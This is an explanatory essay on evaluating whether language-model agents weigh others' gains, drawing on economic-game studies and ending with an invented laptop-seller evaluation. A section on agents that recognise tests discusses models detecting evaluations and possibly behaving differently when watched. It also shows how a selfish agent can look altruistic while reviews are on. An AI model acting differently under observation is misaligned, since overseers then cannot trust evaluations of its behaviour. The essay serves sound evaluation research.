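Instructions can also produce generosity. In *The Emergence of Altruism in Large-Language-Model Agents Society*, Li, Jia and Zhao (2025) simulated 225 residents choosing among nine city blocks. A move could make one resident better off while lowering the residents' total satisfaction. Gemini 2.5 Pro and the DeepSeek models tended to favour total satisfaction, which the researchers attribute to an inherent altruism. But every agent had been told to consider both its own utility and that of the whole system. OpenAI's o1-mini and o3-mini received the same instruction and mostly put themselves first. This difference could come from how the models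 interpret the instruction, so it may not reflect how they would behave without it.

Telling agents to be selfish doesn't guarantee that they will be. In *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, Ng and Shen (2026) had 18 agents barter goods and told each that it had no obligation to cooperate and that its only goal was its own total utility. They argue that any cooperation must therefore be strategic. This is true only if the agents follow the instruction completely, and even the agent that Lu and colleagues trained to be selfish showed some dislike of being ahead of others.

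An evaluator can control for the task instructions by leaving the objective out, then adding different objectives in separate runs, as Erlei and Meub did with their experts. If an agent with no stated objective still helps at a cost, and helps less as the cost rises, the task instructions are probably not the reason. However, most deployed models also receive a system prompt, a text from the developer or operating company that comes before the user's message, so the evaluator has to vary that too.

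### Rewording the same decision

In *Benevolent Dictators?*, Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2025) tested how much changes to the prompt matter in the dictator game, using eight models, including Claude 3 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4.1 mini and DeepSeek V3. In the standard version, the model had $10 to divide with another participant. The researchers then varied one element at a time, with eight system prompts, eight amounts and eight units, which included currencies, litres of water and kilograms of rice. They ran ten neutral wordings of the task ten times each, for up to 100 answers per model and version.

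Most models usually split the money evenly, whereas people give away about 28 percent on average. When the models didn't split it evenly, they mostly gave away more than half. Gemini, Grok 3 mini and Llama 3 70B often gave away most of the money, while Qwen 2.5 7B was more likely to keep it.

Short system prompts such as "You are a helpful assistant" made little difference to most models. Longer ones, modelled on those of commercial chatbots, sometimes made a large difference. The DeepSeek and Grok prompts both made Gemini and GPT-4.1 mini more generous, but the Claude prompt had little effect on any model. An evaluator who tested GPT-4.1 mini under only one of these prompts could attribute the prompt's effect to the model.

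Gemini also gave away much more when the unit was "BTC" than when it was "Bitcoin". Both names refer to the same currency, so how much Gemini values the recipient's payoff can't explain the difference. Claude and DeepSeek stayed close to an even split in nearly all versions, so the wording probably doesn't explain their generosity, but a habit of dividing things in half may.

Even the order in which a prompt lists the options can change how often a model cooperates. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, ran 12 small open-weight models through repeated prisoner's dilemmas and other classic games. Listing the two actions in the opposite order lowered Qwen3-14B's cooperation rate by 58 percentage points and Llama 3.1 8B's by 40. Changes to the prompt's content, such as a new persona or a request to reason step by step,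 had a statistically significant effect in 56 of 111 comparisons, compared with 8 of 71 for changes that only presented the same information differently. The request to reason lowered Qwen3-8B's cooperation rate by 99 points.

An evaluator needs many wordings as well as many runs. Suppose an expert always cures the problem under six wordings and never under four others, with ten runs of each. The cure rate is 60 percent. Because the answers vary only between wordings, there are effectively ten observations, and the standard error is about 16 points rather than the 5 or so obtained by treating all 100 answers as independent. The evidence that the agent cares about others is stronger if its choices stay the same across wordings and change when the payoffs change.

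### Buyers who leave reviews

A selfish seller may supply good products because dissatisfied buyers would warn others. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studied this in a market with six sellers and six buyers, all played by language models. In each round, a seller chose high or low quality, and the buyer ordered a customised product, a standard one or nothing. The same two agents never met twice. If the buyer ordered a product, the payoffs were as follows:

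| Seller's choice | Buyer orders customised | Buyer orders standard |
|---|---|---|
| High quality | Seller 2, buyer 3 | Seller 0, buyer 2 |
| Low quality | Seller 3, buyer 0 | Seller 1, buyer 1 |

High quality always costs the seller 1. It is worth 3 to a buyer who ordered a customised product and 1 to a buyer who ordered a standard one. In a single anonymous sale, a selfish seller therefore supplies low quality. A buyer who expects this orders the standard product, and both earn 1.

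Reviews can give even a self-interested seller a reason to be honest. A seller with a good reputation can earn 2 in every round from customised orders. If it supplies low quality once, it gains 1 immediately, but reviews may reduce its income by 1 in every later round. With a discount factor δ, those losses are worth δ/(1 − δ), so honesty earns at least as much as cheating if δ is at least 0.5. Zhu and colleagues set δ to 0.99 and told every agent that it was self-interested. In one version, buyers posted a public message about the seller after each sale. In the other, sellers were told that no message would be posted.

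| Model | High quality, no reviews | High quality, reviews | Customised orders, no reviews | Customised orders, reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning mode | 11% | 99% | 8% | 95% |
| Kimi K2 | 26% | 99% | 15% | 38% |
| o4-mini | 82% | 83% | 27% | 72% |
| Qwen3-235B | 20% | 67% | 1% | 62% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, chat mode | 17% | 71% | 19% | 46% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 80% | 1% | 35% |
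| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0% | 35% | 19% | 20% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0% | 13% | 3% | 0% |

DeepSeek's reasoning model almost always supplied high quality in the market with reviews, but rarely did without them. Its sellers also earned more with reviews, 1.91 per round instead of 1.06, so selfishness is enough to explain the change. An evaluator who saw only the market with reviews might take the high quality as a sign that the model is considerate.

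The comparison doesn't rule out concern, however, because the reviews also changed what buyers ordered. If a share p of buyers order customised products and the rest order standard ones, high quality is worth 1 + 2p to the average buyer. A seller who ignores the future supplies it if

λ ≥ 1/(1 + 2p)

At DeepSeek's rates of customised orders, this threshold is 0.86 without reviews and 0.34 with them. A seller with a λ of 0.5 would therefore have switched from low to high quality when reviews were added, even if it cared nothing for its reputation. The evaluator can separate concern for reputation from care for others by scripting buyers who always order customised products, telling the seller this, and turning the reviews on and off. In an anonymous sale to these buyers, a selfish seller supplies low quality, while any seller with a λ above one-third supplies high quality.

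High quality without reviews isn't conclusive evidence of caring either. At the rate of customised orders that o4-mini's sellers faced, their behaviour would imply a λ of at least 0.65. But the same model never gave anything in Zhu and colleagues' donation game without messages, where a donor gave up 1 for the recipient to get 5. Any λ above 0.2 would have made it give. The sellers may have expected good quality to attract customised orders, although buyers had to order without knowing the quality.

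### Anonymous sales and known last rounds

The evaluator should make each sale a one-off that nobody else will learn about, and remove names and trading histories. If an agent understands these conditions and keeps helping at a cost, it isn't doing so to protect its reputation.

An announced last round also removes later rewards, but the evaluator has to interpret the earlier rounds carefully. Selfish agents won't help in the last round, so helping in the round before it earns no reward, and the same argument applies back to the first round. By this reasoning, called backward induction, selfish agents should refuse to help from the start of a game with a known end.

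Zhu and colleagues tested this in their donation game with nine agents and 36 rounds. Recipients posted messages about donors, as buyers did in the market. When the game had no announced end, DeepSeek's reasoning model gave in every round and o4-mini gave 98 percent of the time. When the agents knew when it would end, these rates fell to zero and 2 percent, but GPT-4o mini still gave 96 percent of the time and Llama 4 Maverick 54 percent.

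Zhu and colleagues call such giving irrational, which assumes that the agents wanted only their own payoff, as the prompt told them to. An agent with a λ above 0.2 would also give. But in the endless game, GPT-4o mini gave 36 percent of the time without messages and 99 percent of the time with them. The recipient gained 5 in both cases, so the messages also influenced how often the model gave.

Backward induction may describe language models poorly, because it requires each agent to expect the others to reason the same way. A selfish agent that instead expects others to keep rewarding a good reputation may help until near the end of the game. Zhu and colleagues' prompts also had an optional passage recommending backward induction in games with a known end, so an agent that refused from the start to help may have been following that advice.

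A model may also have learned that people defect in last rounds. Bin Tareaf changed the payoffs of a ten-round prisoner's dilemma so that cooperating was always better for the player. Qwen3-32B always cooperated in the first nine rounds but defected in 32 percent of last rounds, even though defecting could only lower its score. Three of the ten models with usable results sometimes defected in the last round in this way.

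The evaluator should look mainly at the last round, where a selfish agent can see without a chain of reasoning that helping won't benefit it. The evaluator can also add a version in which helping costs nothing in the last round. If the agent stops helping in that version too, the words "last round" may be affecting it more than the loss of future rewards.

### Games the model may have read about

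Classic economic games appear in many papers and textbooks, so a model may repeat the published answer instead of working one out from the payoffs. Changing the game's story is a partial control. Cook and colleagues, for example, turned the dictator game into a currency trade. A stronger control is to change the payoffs so that the published answer is no longer the best one.

Bin Tareaf tested models on the standard ultimatum game over 100 points and on an altered version. In the altered version, refusing an offer gives the responder 40 points instead of nothing, so a selfish responder should refuse any offer below 40. The models received offers from 10 to 50 in both versions. Only R1-Distill, a small model trained to reason, switched at the right point. It refused offers of 37 or less more than 95 percent of the time and accepted offers of 40 or more.

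Qwen3-32B had no clear threshold in the ordinary version. In the altered one, it refused offers up to 30 but accepted 33 and 37, although refusing them would have earned it more. Bin Tareaf interprets this as recall of the common claim that people refuse offers below about a third.

Mild altruism fits these choices too. If the proposer gets nothing after a refusal, an altruistic responder accepts an offer x when

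x + λ(100 − x) ≥ 40

A λ of 0.12 gives a threshold of about 32, where Qwen3-32B switched. Such a responder would also accept every offer in the ordinary game. An evaluator could distinguish the two explanations by changing the payment for refusing. The table shows the lowest offer each type would accept.

| Payment for refusing | Selfish | Altruistic, λ = 0.12 | Repeats a remembered threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
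| 20 | 20 | 9 | 33 |
| 40 | 40 | 32 | 33 |
| 60 | 60 | 55 | 33 |

Qwen3-8B accepted every offer in both versions, even an offer of 10 points when it would have received 40 for refusing. Its λ may be at least one-third, or it may have ignored the payment for refusing. The evaluator could test this by raising that payment to 95. An agent with a λ of 0.5 would then refuse 10 points, because accepting would be worth only 55 to it.

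To rule out recall, researchers need to change the game, not just ask models whether they recognise it. Bin Tareaf asked models separately to name the experiment, and their answers didn't predict their behaviour in the games. A model can recognise a game and still work out its choice, or it can follow a familiar pattern without being able to name the source.

The evaluator can also invent games. *General Social Agents* (2025) created three-player allocation games that were not in its model's training data, though it used them to predict human choices. Published games can enter the training data of later models, so the evaluator should generate new payoffs and stories for each test. If the agent's switching point keeps moving to where a single λ predicts, recall is unlikely to explain its choices.

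### Agents that recognise a test

A model may realise that it is being tested even in a game it has never seen. It might then treat customers well because it expects the evaluator to check, or badly because it assumes the customers don't exist. Since the bias could go either way, we can't simply correct an estimate of λ upwards or downwards.

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 models can recognise tests. They collected 746 records of models at work, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use, and asked each model to say which kind each one was. A model's score was how often it rated a random test record as more test-like than a random real one, with ties counted as half, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect recognition scores 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model in each commercial family did best. *Evaluation Awareness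 Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) likewise found that larger open-weight models were better at detecting tests.

These scores measure what a model can do when asked. They don't show that a model thinks about tests while trading, or that it changes its behaviour when it does. But Li and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers changed safety-relevant behaviour by altering the internal signals linked to test awareness, so the possibility is real.

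Searching a model's reasoning for mentions of a test can miss cases where the model notices the test but doesn't write about it. Frequent mentions can still be a serious problem. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model so often wrote that it was being tested.

An evaluator can use Li and colleagues' method to check whether an agent can tell a market game from real trading. A fresh copy of the agent reads a mix of records from both and tries to tell them apart. A fresh copy is better because asking the trading agent could make it suspicious. The evaluator then compares obvious and well-disguised versions of the game with the same payoffs. If the expert cures 60 percent of serious problems in the obvious versions and 20 percent in the disguised ones, the higher figure is a poor guide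 to how it would treat real customers. Similar rates would be evidence that test recognition doesn't explain the expert's behaviour, as long as the disguise works.

### Money that nobody receives

Most of these experiments involve no real money. The model loses nothing by giving away an imaginary $10, and it hurts nobody by cheating an imaginary customer. Critics can therefore argue that its choices show neither generosity nor selfishness.

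Making the imaginary sums larger doesn't solve this problem. Einwiller and colleagues found that Gemini became more generous as the amount grew, whereas people tend to become less so. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) multiplied all the payoffs in a repeated dilemma by the same number. This leaves the trade-offs between the players unchanged, but cooperation shifted substantially in five commercial models, and the size of the shift depended on the language.

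Random choice could explain some sensitivity to scale. Under the logit rule, an agent chooses its preferred option more reliably when payoffs are larger, so its cooperation rate in a one-shot choice might rise from 60 to 80 percent. Larger payoffs can't lower the rate from 60 to 40 percent, because that would mean the agent now prefers the other option. A shift across 50 percent in a one-shot choice would therefore be evidence against a fixed λ.

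One reply to the critics is that deployed agents do move money. Ng and Shen note that companies and people are starting to use agents to trade, negotiate and allocate resources on their behalf. When a selling agent gives a discount, it changes what its user earns and what a real buyer pays, although the agent's own payoff still depends on how it is defined.

However, real payments alone may not change the agent's choices, because it can't distinguish between two identical prompts when only one leads to a payment. If the prompt says the money is real, the agent may not believe it. An evaluator could run the same decision in a working shop, with the consent of everyone whose money is at stake, and compare the results with the simulation. If the agent helps equally often at equal costs in both, we have less reason to worry that the imaginary stakes distorted the test. Otherwise, the shop results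 are the better guide to how it will treat customers.

### Changing the signals inside a model

Looking inside a model may not avoid these difficulties. *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* studied how Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, divided $100 in the dictator game. Two prompts differed by one word, describing the model as either a "generous" or a "selfish" decision maker. It gave an average of 49.1 percent under the "generous" prompt and 22.1 percent under the "selfish" one. Without either word, it gave 46.4 percent.

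The researchers used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into many simpler signals called features. They kept the features that differed between the two prompts and did so in the same direction across eight other pairs, which varied the wording and the amount. From these, they selected the 2,048 with the largest average differences, about 0.02 percent of the total.

They then sorted the active features by the kind of task in which each usually appears. One group of 328 features was relatively more active in tasks that need several steps of reasoning, such as mathematics problems, and another group of 327 was relatively more active in quicker judgements, such as whether a film review is positive.

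To test whether these features affect giving, the researchers kept the generous prompt but replaced some features' activity with the values recorded under the selfish prompt. Making this change to the reasoning group lowered giving by 10.3 percentage points, more than a third of the gap between the two prompts. Changing the other group lowered it by only 1 point, and changing the same number of features chosen at random from the remaining candidates lowered it by 0.6 points.

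The researchers also combined the differences in both groups into a single adjustment that they could add to the model's activity without using either persona. Adding it moved the model towards an even split, and subtracting it moved giving towards zero. The adjustment had similar effects in other games. In a trust game, where an investor sends money that another player may partly return, the model invested 16.4 percent of its money without the adjustment, 43.2 percent with it added and 2.8 percent with it subtracted.

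These interventions are good evidence that the features influence generous answers. It is less clear that the features represent concern for the recipient. As with Cook and colleagues' "fair" prompt, they may only encode how the character described in the prompt behaves. The interventions also did not test what happens when the features are missing from the model's ordinary answers, so we don't know how much of its usual 46.4 percent depends on them.

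In the ultimatum game, adding the adjustment made the model offer more as a proposer, but it also raised the smallest offer the model would accept as a responder. Greater concern for the proposer should make a responder less willing to refuse a low offer, so a stronger demand for fairness would explain both changes better.

The adjustment might also simply push the model towards larger numbers, since a larger number meant a more generous or fairness-minded answer in all of these games. The researchers checked this with three arithmetic puzzles, and the adjustment hardly changed the answers. But a puzzle's correct answer may be harder to shift than a free choice about money. Asking the model how much it would keep would be a closer check, because a more generous answer would then be a smaller number.

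An evaluator could search for concern more directly by looking for features that respond to what the other party gains. In the expert market, the evaluator could make a cure worth 10, 5 or nothing to the customer while keeping its cost at 4. If blocking certain features made the expert ignore these differences but still respond to its own costs, those features would be better candidates for concern than features that only change how much the model gives.

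## A complete evaluation worked with numbers

Suppose a company wants an AI agent to sell refurbished laptops for it, and asks an evaluator whether the agent gives any weight to buyers' gains. The evaluation below and all the agents' results are invented, but the statistical methods come from published work. The agent's "own" payoff is the company's profit, so λ is the weight the agent gives to a pound gained by a buyer relative to a pound of profit for the company.

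The evaluator first checks that the agent can trade competently in a competitive market, then measures λ in one-off sales with hidden quality. The last stage repeats those sales with public reviews, with reworded prompts and with agents whose preferences the evaluator has set.

### A plan before any data

An evaluator who keeps rewording a prompt may eventually make an agent look generous or selfish. Vaccaro (2026) demonstrates this problem in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, using the example of anchoring, the pull of an earlier number on a later estimate. Vaccaro ran 2,430 combinations of model, prompt, question and data-cleaning rule. Some showed strong anchoring, some none and some the reverse, so a researcher could have reported whichever result they preferred.

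Vaccaro's remedy is preregistration, which means publishing the hypotheses, prompts and planned analysis before collecting data. Horton and colleagues had seen little benefit in this when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that low costs make preregistration more necessary, because a researcher can try many versions without leaving a record of them.

*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) proposes running the registered experiment on the first suitable model released after registration, since nobody can have tuned the prompts to it. The paper tests 11 configurations on two tasks where the true effect was zero. In about 73% of cases where a configuration produced a false effect on one model, it produced none on the next.

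The laptop company wants a verdict on this agent, so its evaluator can't wait for another model. The evaluator can still develop the prompts on other models and run the tested agent only after the plan is public. The plan also includes rules for when to stop. For example, if the agent fails the competitive market, the evaluator won't interpret any later results.

### A market that checks competence

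Each laptop again costs £60 and is worth £100 to the buyer. A scripted rival sells the same laptop, and the rival's profit goes to no one. The agent sees the rival's price before setting its own. The buyer chooses the cheaper seller, or the agent if the prices are equal. The rival charges between £62 and £80 in 50 rounds and £55 in another ten.

In the 50 rounds, a selfish agent does best by matching the rival's price, and so does an altruistic one with λ below 1. An inequity-averse agent also matches it, because the buyer never gains less than the company at these prices. When the rival charges £55, all three give up the sale, since matching would lose the company £5 and the buyer gets the same deal from the rival.

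The agent matched the price in 48 of the 50 rounds and declined all ten loss-making sales. The plan required 90% correct choices, so the agent passed. It also answered questions about the rules correctly, a check that Erlei and Meub used before their expert markets. The evaluator now knows that the agent can read costs and prices, but an agent with a λ of either 0 or 0.9 would have produced this record.

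### Five versions of the same sale

In the second stage, the buyer has already paid a fixed price, and the agent chooses whether to fit a good battery or a poor one. The good battery costs the company £4 more. The buyer can't tell which one the agent chose, posts no review and never returns. The good battery is worth more to buyers who will use the laptop more. An agent that weighs payoffs fits the good battery if λ times the buyer's gain is at least £4.

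| Buyer's gain from the good battery | Smallest λ at which the agent fits it |
|---|---|
| £0 | none is enough |
| £5 | 0.8 |
| £10 | 0.4 |
| £20 | 0.2 |
| £40 | 0.1 |

An agent that fits the good battery when the buyer gains £20 or £40, but not when the buyer gains £10, has a λ between 0.2 and 0.4. The buyer who gains nothing is going to replace the battery anyway, so fitting a good one wastes £4. An agent that still fits the good battery for that buyer is probably following a rule.

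In half the scenarios, the company earns more from the sale than the buyer gains, whichever battery the agent fits, and in the other half it earns less. When the company earns more, an inequity-averse agent with α = 0.2 and β = 0.6 would fit the good battery for anyone who gains £5 or more, and when the company earns less, it would do so for nobody. An agent with a constant λ would behave the same in both halves. The prompt contains no objective. It also specifies that the agent will always be the seller, which removes a Kantian agent's reason to imagine itself as the buyer.

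### How many scenarios the evaluator needs

Suppose the evaluator wants to know whether a reworded prompt changes how often the agent fits good batteries, and doesn't want to miss a rise from 10% to 25%. The usual standard is 80% power at the 5% level. This means that the test detects a real rise of that size 80% of the time, and reports a difference 5% of the time when there is none. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for the number of independent trials. With one answer per scenario and different scenarios for each prompt, it becomes

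n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.25 × 0.75) / (0.25 − 0.10)² ≈ 97

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The evaluator therefore needs about 100 trials for each prompt. Smaller differences need many more trials. For example, telling 10% from 15% would need about 680 for each prompt.

The evaluator can use slightly fewer scenarios by running the same ones with both prompts and comparing the answers scenario by scenario. If the two sets of answers had a correlation of 0.3, about 70 scenarios would be enough. The evaluator doesn't know the correlation in advance, so they still plan for 100.

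Like repeated runs of one wording, repeated runs of one scenario are not independent. Suppose the agent fits good batteries 25% of the time overall, and half the variance in its answers comes from differences between scenarios. The table shows how far the measured rate would typically be from the true rate.

| Design | Answers | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 scenarios, 10 runs each | 100 | 10.2 points |
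| 10 scenarios, 100 runs each | 1,000 | 9.7 points |
| 100 scenarios, 1 run each | 100 | 4.3 points |
| 100 scenarios, 10 runs each | 1,000 | 3.2 points |

Collecting 900 extra answers on the same ten scenarios hardly improves the estimate, though it would help if the evaluator cared only about those scenarios. *New Report*, published in 2026 by NIST, the US standards agency, distinguishes a model's performance on a fixed set of questions from its performance on the wider population of similar questions. The company wants to know about the wider population because its future sales will differ from those in the test.

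Miller found that standard errors that account for related questions can be three times as large as those that treat every answer as independent. *evalci* (2026) describes free software for calculating such errors. Miller also advises against lowering a model's temperature, the setting that controls its randomness, just to reduce noise. An agent that fits good batteries 40% of the time in every scenario might never fit one at a temperature of zero, which would make it look more selfish than it is.

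The evaluator writes 100 scenarios with different laptops, buyers and wording, and runs each once at all five gains, in separate conversations.

### Checking the test on known cases

Before judging the tested agent, the evaluator gives the same language model three separate instructions: to care only about the company's profit, to count a buyer's pound as 50p, and always to fit the good battery. The table shows how often each agent fitted the good battery, with the tested agent in the bottom row.

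| Agent | Gain £0 | £5 | £10 | £20 | £40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Told to be selfish | 1% | 1% | 2% | 1% | 3% |
| Told to count the buyer's pound as 50p | 1% | 12% | 77% | 98% | 99% |
| Told always to fit the good battery | 99% | 100% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| Tested agent | 2% | 5% | 18% | 73% | 98% |

The test clearly separates the known cases. The second agent switches between £5 and £10, as it should with a λ of 0.5. If the selfish and altruistic agents had both fitted good batteries 40% of the time, the evaluator would have had to stop, because the test would not have distinguished them. Intermediate cases matter as well as extreme ones, since Abels and colleagues' method worked less well on them.

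Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, adds the opposite check by testing an unchanged model twice. Any difference between the two results must be noise. Kaplan did this with 40 versions of two models, and the difference in self-interested answers was statistically significant for only two versions, about as many as chance would produce. In the laptop test, a second run of the agent gave 15% at a gain of £10, compared with 18% in the first run, a difference well within the expected noise.

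### The tested agent's weight on the buyer

The tested agent fitted the good battery 18% of the time at £10 (95% interval about 10% to 26%) and 73% at £20 (about 64% to 82%). The first interval is entirely below 50% and the second entirely above it, so the evaluator can place λ between 0.2 and 0.4.

The logit rule gives a more precise estimate. The log-odds of fitting the good battery are κ(λ × gain − 4), so the two rates give

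κ(10λ − 4) = −1.52 and κ(20λ − 4) = 0.99

The solution is κ ≈ 1 and λ ≈ 0.25. These values predict rates of 2% at a gain of zero, 6% at £5 and over 99% at £40. The predictions are close to the agent's actual rates of 2%, 5% and 98%, which the calculation didn't use.

At a gain of £20, the agent fitted the good battery 74% of the time when the company was ahead and 72% when it was behind. With only 50 scenarios in each half, the evaluator can't rule out a moderate difference. But the inequity-averse agent described earlier would have fitted the good battery nearly every time when the company was ahead and almost never when it was behind.

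### Repeating the sales under other conditions

In the version with public reviews, the prompt says that a buyer with a poor battery may post a complaint. The chance is 2% for each pound that the buyer has missed out on, and a complaint costs the company £30 in later sales. A poor battery therefore costs the company an average of 60p for every pound it costs the buyer. A seller that plans ahead fits the good battery if

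(λ + 0.6) × gain ≥ 4

The evaluator also reverses the order of the two options, adds the system prompt the company plans to use, and switches off the model's step-by-step reasoning. Switching off reasoning made a difference in Kaplan's results. When it reasoned first, a small model trained on medical advice that was three-quarters harmful gave about as many acceptable answers to questions of self-interest as one trained only on correct advice. With reasoning off, its rate of acceptable answers was 30 points lower.

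| Condition | Gain £0 | £5 | £10 | £20 | £40 | Estimated λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2% | 5% | 18% | 73% | 98% | 0.25 |
| Options reversed | 3% | 8% | 22% | 70% | 99% | 0.25 |
| Company's system prompt | 1% | 4% | 13% | 66% | 99% | 0.23 |
| Reasoning off | 7% | 14% | 27% | 61% | 96% | 0.24 |
| Public reviews | 2% | 56% | 98% | 100% | 100% | not estimated |

Without reasoning, the agent chose less reliably. Its κ fell from 1.0 to 0.6, but its λ stayed almost the same. An evaluator who looked only at the drop from 73% to 61% at £20 might have concluded that the agent cared less about buyers.

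Reviews made the agent much more likely to fit a good battery for a buyer who gained £5, so it does respond to its reputation. This also suggests that the agent believed the original sales were free of reviews. If it hadn't, it would have been just as careful in those sales, but it fitted a good battery only 5% of the time when the buyer gained £5.

With the company's system prompt, the rate at £20 fell from 73% to 66%. Chance could explain the fall, but that doesn't prove the prompt has no effect. Kaplan recommends reporting how large an undetected change could be. Here the 90% interval runs from a fall of 18 points to a rise of 4. Even an 18-point fall would leave the rate at 55%, so the agent would still switch between £10 and £20.

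With so many conditions, some differences will look significant by chance. If an evaluator makes 20 independent comparisons at the 5% level and nothing has changed, there is a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends deciding in advance which comparisons count and how to correct for their number. In the evaluator's plan, the primary question is where the agent switches in the original sales.

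### From results to a verdict

The plan also specifies how to interpret each pattern of results. In the table, "common" means the whole 95% interval is above one half, and "rare" means the whole interval is below it. Each row refers to sales without reviews unless it mentions reviews.

| Pattern of results | Verdict |
|---|---|
| The agent fails the competitive market | Cannot tell; it may not understand costs and prices |
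| The known selfish and altruistic agents act alike | Cannot tell; the test doesn't detect concern |
| Good batteries are rare at every gain, in every wording | λ is below 0.1, which includes selfishness and spite |
| Rare up to £10 and common from £20, in every wording | λ is between 0.2 and 0.4 |
| Common at every gain, including £0 | The agent follows a rule; cannot tell whether it also weighs payoffs |
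| Common when the company is ahead, rare when it is behind | Inequity aversion; one λ doesn't describe the agent |
| Common with reviews, rare at every gain without them | The agent protects its reputation; λ is below 0.1 |
| The switching point moves when the wording changes | Cannot tell; the agent has no single λ in these sales |
| Close to one half at every gain | Cannot tell; the agent may be choosing at random |

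The evaluation puts the tested agent's λ between 0.2 and 0.4, with a best estimate of 0.25. At 0.25, the agent will spend £4 of the company's money when the buyer gains more than about £16. The company may welcome this or want to train it out. The result covers only one-off laptop sales with hidden quality, so the agent could treat a rival, or a buyer haggling over the price, quite differently.

### An agent that looks altruistic until the reviews disappear

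Now suppose that another supplier offers the company a different agent, and the evaluator tests it only in the version with public reviews.

| Condition | Gain £0 | £5 | £10 | £20 | £40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public reviews | 2% | 27% | 88% | 99% | 100% |
| No reviews | 2% | 3% | 1% | 2% | 3% |

The first row looks like good evidence of altruism. The agent spends the company's money on buyers, more often when they gain more, and doesn't waste a good battery on a buyer who has no use for it. An evaluator who fitted the logit rule to the rates at £5 and £10 would get a λ of 0.60, more than twice the first agent's.

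A selfish agent would produce the same pattern. When the buyer stands to gain £10 from a good battery, supplying a poor one brings a 20% chance of a complaint that costs the agent £30, or £6 on average, so a £4 battery is worth buying. When the gain is £5, the average loss is only £3, so it isn't. A selfish agent responds to the buyer's gain because buyers who lose more complain more. The zero-gain sale doesn't distinguish selfishness from care, since a buyer who loses nothing has no reason to complain. Adding scenarios or changing the wording wouldn't distinguish them either.

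When the evaluator removes the reviews, the agent almost never chooses good batteries, whatever the gain. Its λ is therefore below 0.1. The apparent value of 0.60 came from the reviews, which made the company stand to lose 60p for each pound the buyer lost.

Human traders have shown a similar pattern. In *The Behavioralist Meets the Market*, List (2006) found that traders who seemed to have social preferences in controlled experiments acted more selfishly in their own marketplace. Suppliers who expected repeat business provided better quality only when a third party could certify it.

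Reputation and concern can also work together, as they did for the first agent. In *Trust among Internet Traders*, Bolton, Katok and Ockenfels (2004) found in experiments that sellers' own trustworthiness couldn't sustain trade without a feedback system, but that the two together largely could. The company might therefore be happy to use the second agent on a site with reliable reviews, but it shouldn't let that agent sell where buyers have no way to complain.

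### What others need to check the verdict

The report should let another evaluator repeat the test and see how much discretion the first evaluator had. The templates from Vaccaro and from Thomas and colleagues cover most of what the report must state, and the rest follows from the design of this test.

- Whose money counts as the agent's own, what every option pays each party, and what the agent knows about reviews and later sales.
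- The exact model version, the dates of the test, and the temperature, reasoning and length settings. For an agent, this includes its tools, its memory and the software around the model, which NAAIMES (2026), a best-practice document on automated evaluations, lists among the extra difficulties of testing agents.
- Every prompt word for word, including the system prompt and the instructions for the known cases.
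- How many prompts and models the evaluator tried before settling on the final version.
- The number of scenarios and the number of runs of each, given separately, with standard errors that treat the scenario as the independent unit.
- The results for every gain and condition, including those that don't support the verdict.
- The rule for refusals and unreadable answers. If the agent had refused to choose in ten of the 100 scenarios at £20 and fitted 73 good batteries, its rate would be 73% with the refusals counted and 81% without them.
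- The verdict table as it stood before the test, any departures from the plan, and the raw answers and code.

Publishing the code lets others reproduce the final result, but, as Vaccaro points out, it doesn't show which other versions the evaluator tried and dropped. Outsiders also can't confirm that the evaluator kept the tested agent out of the pilot work. They can be more confident once the developer releases a new version and the evaluator runs the registered test on it unchanged. Thomas and colleagues did this with their own experiment. Of the seven configurations that had produced a false effect on the previous model, six didn't produce one on the new model. If the laptop agent's successor also switches between £10 and £20, tuned prompts are an unlikely explanation. If it switches somewhere else, the first result may have depended on the prompts, or the new version may give buyers a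 different weight.
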